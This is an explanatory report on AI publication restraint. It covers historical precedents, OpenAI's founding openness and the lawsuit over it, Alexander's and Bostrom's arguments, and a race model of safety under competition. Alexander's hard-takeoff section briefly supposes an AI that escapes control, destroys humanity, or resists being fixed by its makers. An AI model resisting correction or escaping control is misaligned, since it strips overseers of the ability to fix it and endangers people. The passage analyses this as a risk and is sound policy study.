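# Publication norms as an early tool for AI coordination, from OpenAI's openness to GPT-2's staged release and after

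## What publication norms are and how other sciences have held back results

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, and to whom. In most of science, researchers are expected to publish promptly and in full so that colleagues can check their results and build on them. Publication restraint instead means withholding a result, delaying it, or publishing only part of it. In the late 2010s, some people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) came to think that rival developers could agree on restraint among themselves, without waiting for governments. The best-known trial began in February 2019, when the research lab OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and held back the full version for nine months.

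### What an AI project can withhold

An AI model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that the model learns in training, and code that defines its structure. Anyone with both can run and modify the model. A project also produces other things, such as data and papers, and its developers can release or withhold each one separately. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains what people can do with access to code, data and weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) also covers access to papers and running models.

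| What a developer can release | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| The fact of a result | Know that the thing is possible, and decide whether to try it |
| The paper | Learn the method and start on a replication |
| The training code | Rebuild the model's structure and train it from scratch, given data and computing power |
| The training data | Inspect what went into the model and, with the code, train a similar one |
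| The weights | With the code for the model's structure, run or retrain it at very low computing cost |
| Use of the running model | Send it requests and get answers, on the owner's terms |

Replication here means using public material to build an equivalent of a model that its developer has withheld. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane describes it roughly as code plus data plus computing power. The computing power costs more for larger models, and a paper alone provides less of what is needed to replicate them.

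An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, though most of their developers don't release the training data or the training process. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back afterward. Downloaders can also remove the developer's safeguards, as Seger and colleagues stress, and no one can make them install a repaired version.

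Solaiman counts six levels of access to AI systems, from systems whose existence outsiders do not know about to systems with every component available for download. Two of the options in between recur throughout the history of AI publication. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, and studies the effects between steps. Under structured access, people use the model through a controlled service and never receive the weights, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off abusers.

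### The open habits of machine learning

Machine learning, the branch of AI that trains models on data, was an unusually open field in the 2010s. Researchers wrote short papers for a few large conferences and posted them online, often before peer review had finished. They were also expected to upload the code and, where training was expensive, the trained model. Nobody owned the ideas in a paper, so an author could demand a citation but had no say in what others built with them.

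There were good scientific reasons for this. As Shevlane explains, the best description of a model is the model itself, so sharing it lets other scientists verify that it performs as its authors claim. Papers also advanced researchers' careers, since companies and universities hired and promoted people based on them. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) adds two political reasons: openness spreads the benefits of research widely, and secrecy could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. Support for openness was strong enough that many researchers protested in 2018 against a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because it would charge readers.

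AI laboratories never fully met the ideal of open publication. Google and Facebook trained models on in-house datasets that they did not share, and few laboratories always published everything others would need to reproduce their work. Their motives were mostly practical or commercial. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, observed that when AI researchers withheld results, they usually did so to protect intellectual property. Danger to the public had no formal place in decisions about what to publish. The field gave AI models a kind of what Shevlane called "diplomatic immunity" by treating them as scientific findings, although anyone could put them to practical use.

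### Two aims that restraint can serve

Researchers may withhold a result because it poses an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The standard example is a working recipe for a pathogen. The concern is misuse by people who may have little skill or money and who benefit most from something ready to use.

The other reason is a race dynamic, in which developers cut back on safety because they fear a rival will finish first. The worry here is that a competitor with skilled staff and plenty of computers could make use of a published method, even without the finished model.

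A policy can serve one of these aims without serving the other. Suppose a company publishes a complete account of how it trained a model but offers the model itself only through a monitored service. This makes fraud harder but hardly slows rivals. If the company instead keeps the method secret and sells unrestricted use to anyone, the result is roughly the reverse. Even an announcement without details can work against the second aim, since learning that something is possible may be enough to make a rival start spending. Whether withholding a model "worked" therefore depends on which aim is meant.

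### Why one developer's silence achieves little

Both aims are difficult because a result stays private only as long as everyone who has it keeps quiet. Suppose ten groups can each produce a certain model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With fifty groups, it is about 0.5%. Fairly high average caution therefore gives very little protection, because one group's release is enough to make the model public.

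Holding back results is difficult in AI research. Shevlane notes that the papers at one large conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and that more than half of the field's papers typically come from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Because progress comes in small steps, most of what someone needs to replicate a withheld result is already published. A group that withholds a result also loses the credit if a competitor publishes first.

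Restraint can still be worthwhile. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that even if someone else will publish anyway, a delay can help if defenders use the time. High training costs also reduce the number of groups that have to agree. And the groups in the arithmetic above acted independently, whereas people who expect their rivals to hold back have less reason to rush. Norms are meant to create that expectation, and scientists in other fields had tried to do so several times before AI researchers did.

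### Fission, 1939–40

The nearest precedent to an AI race is physicists' attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history in *Physics Today*, reconstructs it from letters, telegrams and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been urging a secrecy pact since 1935. In March 1939, he and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which might split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

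Szilard's allies then approached other laboratories. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

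Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed the prestige of being first in order to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed by two refugees with no official standing, and a mistaken press item had persuaded them that the news was already out in America. Szilard argued that the Americans should stay silent anyway, because they could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs, and he would have to join the pact. His colleagues were unconvinced and published. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

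The second attempt, in 1940, went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked the editors of American journals to send a small committee any fission papers they were unsure about publishing. The committee circulated each paper by mail and either cleared it or held it, promising that held papers would be published later under their original dates. This was pre-publication review, a serious discussion of possible harms before a result appears. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful.

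Meanwhile, Szilard and others had persuaded several authors, one by one, not to publish. The most important withheld result was probably Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The German error is documented, but Weart's view that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war is speculation.

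The arguments for secrecy in 1940 were much the same as in 1939. But France was falling, the agreement now had to cover only one country, and a handful of editors saw nearly every relevant paper. Most of the physicists were soon doing war work anyway. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

### Cryptography papers, around 1980

In the 1970s academics began to publish serious research on codes, a field until then largely confined to government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open papers would help other governments build codes it could not read. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes two clumsy early attempts to restrict this work. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned an engineering society that its conference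 might break arms-export law, but the conference went ahead. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device, but withdrew the order after protests.

A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then worked out a compromise. Authors could send a manuscript to the agency when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Taking part and complying were both voluntary.

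Accounts differ on how much researchers cooperated with the scheme. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and objected to only two, and that it settled both cases with the authors. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, repeats another writer's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Wallerstein's count seems the better evidence because the field then had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a substantial share. Pierce is more persuasive on why researchers might have cooperated. The NSA was threatening to use export law against those who did not, even though a Justice Department memorandum had found that use of the law unconstitutional.

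The agency itself worried that a voluntary system would catch the ordinary papers and miss the one "blockbuster" that mattered. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a 1989 press report, shows the scheme still running, with the agency approving about 93% of submissions. It also shows that one person could easily bypass the scheme, as John Gilmore did when he sent out a disputed paper over a computer network. He faced no criminal charges.

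### The H5N1 flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011 two research teams wrote papers describing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended against publishing them in full, and the government supported the recommendation. People disagreed over whether publication would help terrorists more than it helped the scientists who needed to know which mutations to watch for in the wild, though as Shevlane recounts, hardly anyone disputed that the virus was dangerous.

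The board could only advise, so its recommendation depended on the cooperation of the authors and two journals, *Science* and *Nature*. They held off publishing for about half a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

### Responsible disclosure of software flaws

Of these arrangements, only the one in computer security became routine. Under this custom, called responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, waits, and then publishes. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes both steps as accepted good practice, since the private warning gives the maker time to fix the flaw and the later publication informs everyone the flaw affects.

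Academic conferences do much to enforce these norms. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), one leading security conference considers a wait of 45 to 90 days consistent with an author's ethical duties and discourages longer waits. Another may reject a paper if its authors warned nobody and cannot justify the delay.

Under this custom, the researcher loses only a few weeks and keeps the credit. The deadline also puts pressure on the software maker, which might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed. Most importantly, the researcher can warn someone who is able to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that this is why publishing a software flaw often improves security while publishing a centrifuge design does not. The custom suits model weights poorly. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability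 in a model it has already released can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the old copies, and the people most likely to misuse them have good reason to keep them.

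## OpenAI is founded on openness, 2015–2016

OpenAI began as a response to Google, which in 2015 owned DeepMind, the London laboratory whose progress most alarmed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. On 25 May Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of founders' emails made public through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. Unlike Szilard, who in 1939 had hoped that rival laboratories would agree to keep quiet, Altman assumed that the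 technology would be developed regardless and looked for a safer way for it to arrive.

### The founders' case

OpenAI launched publicly on 11 December 2015, after funders had committed $1 billion. In the press release, *OpenAI Announced*, technology chief Greg Brockman and research director Ilya Sutskever (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI (2015) also promised there to "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world.

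Altman and Musk explained their thinking that month in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Musk thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower Dr. Evil if he used its work. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as humans, most of whom are good, together contain the bad ones. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

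The founders pictured AI as something like email or phone apps, which "effectively make you superhuman" (from the interview, as quoted in Elektor Magazine) while still feeling like part of you. On this view, giving more people AI would also distribute power more widely.

The argument works only if the AIs in different hands are about equally capable. Brockman made this explicit in March 2016, when he wrote of "many agents with about the same capabilities" keeping a bad actor in check. But when one laboratory publishes its research, it gives everyone else more to work with without making their AIs equal. Altman told Levy that anyone who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Google could therefore read everything OpenAI published, combine it with its own unpublished work, and stay ahead.

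Openness also helped OpenAI hire. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. OpenAI expected to pay less than its rivals, but it could let its scientists publish.

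Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but the founders' formal commitments were weaker. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quotes in a court filing, commits it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The press release included the word "safely", which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the next day. The statement on OpenAI's website now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", with no mention of safety. OpenAI may have dropped the word almost at once, since Alexander quoted the shorter wording on 17 December, though he may have trimmed the quotation himself.

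The founders had privately planned for exceptions to openness from the start. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, and Musk replied "Agree on all". In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander opens with a parable in which some far-sighted people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they mail the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a slight mistake in building the bomb is enough to blow up the hemisphere, and everyone is dead within a week.

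Alexander then argues that Levy and the founders worried about the wrong danger. Asking what Dr. Evil would do with a superhuman AI assumes that he could control it, and Alexander thinks we have no right to expect that anyone will have usable control of the first such system. He instead imagines a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he tests his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first.

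Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him a long enough lead to finish testing. If Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone else willing to skip the tests, can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

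Alexander says this depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to far beyond human ability very quickly, perhaps within a month. His evidence is mostly an analogy with evolution. By his rough figures, it took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years more to get to nuclear weapons. He rates the evolutionary work behind each brain at 90 for cows, 99 for chimpanzees and 100 for modern humans, so almost all the differences that matter in practice fall within a tiny interval at the top. He suspects that once researchers have the basic principles, most of the remaining work may be simulating more neurons. In a hard takeoff, there would be no period in which many people held comparable AIs and kept one another in check.

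His second assumption is that powerful AI is hard to control. Programs rarely work as intended the first time. When Google Maps sends a driver toward a cliff, Google fixes it, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed. Its makers would have to find its faults while it was still weak. A hard takeoff would leave little time for that, and openness would use up that time.

Alexander grants that the founders' plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. If progress is fast and control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a real danger, which he thinks is a reason not to hand over the research. He says little about the remaining possibility, that progress is slow and control is hard. In that case, the argument for secrecy is weaker than he implies, since outsiders would have years to find faults in published systems, though careless developers would have just as long to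 use those systems.

Alexander is less careful about concentrated power. He points out that Microsoft once looked unbeatable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, that copying software costs almost nothing, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. These are good answers to fears of an ordinary monopoly, but Musk feared something worse. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Alexander considers a corporation that secretly builds an AI stronger than the US government, but passes over it quickly because he thinks even rule by Google would be far better than extinction. That comparison will only persuade someone who already thinks openness makes extinction much more likely.

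At the end of the essay he wondered whether the founders knew all this. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying, and he guessed that OpenAI was an act of desperation, a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead with help from academics and open-source programmers. He hoped its leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

### What defenders of openness answered

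Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was promoting a petition for transparency in what AI is used for and how it works, including open-source AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander on the speed of takeoff, arguing that the first human-level AI would require large computing resources. If so, a lone malcontent could do little with the published plans, and the danger would come from large secret projects, which Hibbard wanted the public to oppose. His argument reduces the danger of publishing but doesn't remove it, because the Dr. Amoral of Alexander's story already owns a supercomputer.

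Brockman defended openness more cautiously in March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In answers he first cleared with Musk, he wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away the benefits. An undated page from OpenAI's website, from the years when it listed Musk as a sponsor, said that OpenAI would keep nothing secret for private benefit, but in the long term expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private on safety grounds.

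Brockman and Alexander therefore disagreed less than the launch publicity suggested. Alexander opposed publishing everything up to and including superhuman AI, while Brockman defended openness for the time being.

### Sutskever's email

Sutskever had already accepted most of Alexander's point in private. On 2 January 2016 a critic, whose name remains redacted, wrote to Musk about the interviews in which he and his colleagues praised open-source AI. The critic called the approach "actually very dangerous", linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

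Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the essay fairly, writing that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He did not dispute this, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, answering "Yup".

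So Sutskever gave safety as the reason for becoming less open later and hiring as the reason for staying open until then. The public argument about distributed power could still have been sincere, since Musk repeated it in an April 2016 note to his own chief of staff and said it was why they had created OpenAI. But the email shows that at least two founders expected the laboratory's openness to end, while researchers who joined because they could publish had less reason to expect it. Sutskever also didn't say how anyone would know when AI was close enough for the change, or what other laboratories should do when it came.

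### What the lawsuit added

The email stayed private for eight years. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Five days later OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI with broadly human-level abilities). The body of the post quotes Sutskever through his words about not sharing the science but omits the remark about recruitment that follows.

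Musk dropped the suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the second suit to trial. She called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The certificate gives his claim some support, though the words "when applicable" qualify it heavily. In April 2020 OpenAI amended that sentence of the certificate to say that the company would seek to "distribute" its technology, with no mention of open source.

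The testimony that spring added less than the documents had. Musk said he had donated because of the non-profit and open-source mission. His cross-examiner questioned him about the "Yup" email and asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's running report. Brockman testified that Musk, when he left to pursue AI at Tesla, said the work had to be secret. KTVU's *Live updates* also reports that Brockman answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI open-sourced any technology while Musk was there. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's old web page, which lists open-source software tools among its output. Perhaps he meant its most advanced work, or the live report omitted a qualification.

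These witnesses were rivals with billions of dollars at stake, recalling conversations from a decade earlier, so the emails are much better evidence of what the founders intended. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal. Whether OpenAI's later secrecy served safety or profit is a separate dispute.

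### Where the argument stood by mid-2016

By the summer of 2016, few people on either side wanted permanent, complete openness or immediate, complete secrecy. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) described both extremes as "really bad" in *Clopen AI*, an August essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. People inside and outside the AI safety community still disagreed about whether to fear one company's monopoly on AGI more than misuse of published AGI. No one had settled how fast AI would improve or when laboratories should start withholding work. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work had shaped Alexander's, had already published a longer analysis of how openness affects competition between developers.

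Krakovna considered papers, data and code separately. She thought papers and data were fairly safe to share, since it is hard to reproduce a system from a paper when its many settings were tuned by trial and error. She thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", because anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could reliably shut it down. But releasing no code was impractical, since researchers wanted recognition and needed to check one another's results. As a compromise, a developer might publish the code that defines a system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then judge the goals without being able to build the system.

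Krakovna also suggested that the leading AI companies draw up joint short-term and long-term guidelines on what to share. The founders had not considered such a publication norm among competitors in their emails. She recognized the main difficulty, which is that outsiders can hardly tell how much a company is sharing, so openness and secrecy would both be hard to enforce.

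## The argument that openness speeds up a race, 2016–2017

Most of the early replies to Alexander argued about how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, instead asked how openness affects the gap between the leading developer and everyone behind it. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he ran, issued the paper as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the subject directly, and he called his conclusions tentative.

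By default, he used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, as promptly as practicable. No laboratory went that far. He pointed out that even the most open ones could have installed webcams and microphones to let outsiders listen to research conversations.

He judged the long-term effects of openness by how it would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such an AI to use it for the common good. Openness can help with one of these while making the other worse.

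### A verdict for each kind of openness

In the short term, Bostrom favoured almost every kind of openness, because code and ideas cost next to nothing to copy and sharing them spreads useful techniques. He made an exception for things like code for autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the somewhat longer term, since firms that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on finding them. He thought that one laboratory choosing to be open probably speeds up progress, but he could not determine the effect of a norm or law that pushes every laboratory to be open.

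His long-term verdicts differ more from one kind of openness to another.

| What a developer shares | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good | Probably harmful near the end of a race, because rivals catch up; less harmful early on |
| Data | Good, if it protects users' privacy | Much like code and science, though many datasets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, unless they give away too much about the system itself |
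| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may get worse |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good | Generally good, since it builds trust |

The effect of publishing code and science depends on timing. If dangerous AI is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes today will have spread widely by the final stage anyway. A project could therefore be open now and close later, as Sutskever had privately proposed to Musk. Bostrom thought this plan weakened the hope that openness would stop one group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself, because a developer that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything.

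In her August 2016 survey of the disagreement, Krakovna reduced Bostrom's verdicts to two categories. Technical information, such as papers, data and code, is good to share now but may be bad to share later. Strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, is good to share throughout. This summary treats forecasts as safe to share, but Bostrom had doubts about that. In a footnote, he cited a model in which knowing how capable one's rivals are makes a disaster more likely, even if nobody learns anything that helps them build AI.

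### Present people or all future people

Bostrom thought the overall judgment of openness could depend on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would greatly lengthen lives, a year's delay would deprive nearly 1% of the people now alive of their chance to benefit. Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept the delay only if it lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe by roughly one percentage point or more. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live should accept it for a far smaller reduction in risk, because losing a year matters very little compared with losing the whole future to extinction.

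A close race can also look better to people now alive, because many groups are then more likely to share the benefits. Extra wealth matters less the more a person has, so getting some share matters much more to an individual than getting a large one. A selfish person might therefore reasonably prefer a riskier race with many winners to a safer one with a single winner.

Ten years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, modelled the choice for existing people in detail and found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In a note to the paper, he said he had also planned to analyse timing for someone who wants above all to minimise the risk of extinction, but had left that for later. Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position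 he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

But even in these models, the best plan under many assumptions is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, according to the abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026). A developer with a rival close behind may not be able to pause, so people who want AI soon also have a reason to care about how far ahead the leader is.

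### From a narrower lead to a higher risk

Bostrom's main argument against openness starts from the differences between developers in algorithms, computing power and data. If they all share their algorithms and code, only computing power and data still set them apart. The leader is then less far ahead, and more groups are close behind.

Suppose that part of the work of controlling an AI takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do it and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, perhaps to someone who skips the work. A careful developer in that position may decide that stopping would achieve nothing.

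The same thing happens if safety makes a system perform worse. In Bostrom's example, the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer that is far ahead could accept this for a while and use the time to find better methods or to negotiate an agreement that keeps others from launching the fast version. A developer with a narrow lead would give up the race by running the safe version.

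The number of developers also matters. A large enough group will probably include at least one developer willing to go ahead without safeguards, and the larger the group, the harder it is for all of them to agree to use safeguards.

In this argument, the closeness of the race is more dangerous than its speed. Bostrom accepted that openness might bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time for safety research, but he expected a small increase in openness to change the arrival date only modestly.

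### What openness offers in return

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but he argued that it could also help a very small group win. A footnote gives a toy model in which building an AI takes several key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a researcher working alone has a 10% chance of finding each, and so a 0.1% chance of finding them all. Ten people who pool their work have about a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, which makes them about 276 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding it and the team has a 65% chance. Openness has then cut the team's advantage to a factor of six or seven, which gives the lone researcher a realistic chance of winning.

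He was more sceptical of the founders' idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code might all copy the same flaw, so their AIs would fail in the same way. A balance among AIs also would not necessarily protect people. He observed that competition among many humans did little for the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

The argument from outside scrutiny is stronger. A developer quickly learns whether its system works but gets much less feedback about whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism and have less to gain from speed. Bostrom thought outside scrutiny was an important benefit that did not require publishing everything. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders help with a project's safety work and oversee its plans.

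Sharing can also reduce the prize for winning. Developers who expect to benefit whoever finishes first have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. Bostrom suggested that competitors might own stock in one another, run joint projects, pledge to collaborate, or let a trusted third party monitor everyone's progress. Secrecy only gives the leader more room to slow down, whereas these measures would weaken the motive for racing, though they require rivals to believe one another's promises.

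Bostrom judged that, for someone who wants above all to reduce the risk of extinction, a closer race is bad on balance and wider involvement is good. He did not estimate the size of either effect, so readers who accept his reasoning can still disagree about whether a given laboratory should publish.

### The race model

The footnote about knowing rivals' capabilities refers to a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

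A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum µ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a team that is behind can seldom catch up just by skipping them.

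The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Their choices depend on what they know. Armstrong and colleagues considered three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

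When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its margin over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two bitter rivals, with e = 1, are separated by a margin of 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which it would prefer to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could overtake it only by abandoning every precaution and would gain nothing. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. With a margin of 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90%.

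When two teams each know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again capped at 1, so stronger teams are more careful. Teams that know nothing all choose the same level, µ/(2e) or 1, whichever is lower. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What two teams know | Formula for the chance of disaster | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
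|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(2e) if µ is below 2e; otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e; otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) | 33% | 19% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e; otherwise e/µ − e²/(3µ²) | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

For two bitter rivals with µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. For example, suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own, the stronger team assumes it will probably win and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk is 10%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team's lead is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%.

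Knowing a rival's capability can also make a team more cautious. If the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2, the stronger team takes a 50% risk when it does not know its rival's capability and only a 20% risk when it does. With µ = 2, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge on average, but it is safer in the last column of the table, where the teams are less hostile and capability counts for less. Complete ignorance is never riskier than public or private knowledge.

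Adding teams usually increases the risk. With n teams, the formula for complete ignorance becomes 1 − µ/(en), so when µ = 2, five bitter rivals (e = 1) face a 60% risk, while two would face none. With private or public knowledge, five teams face a risk of about 67%. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

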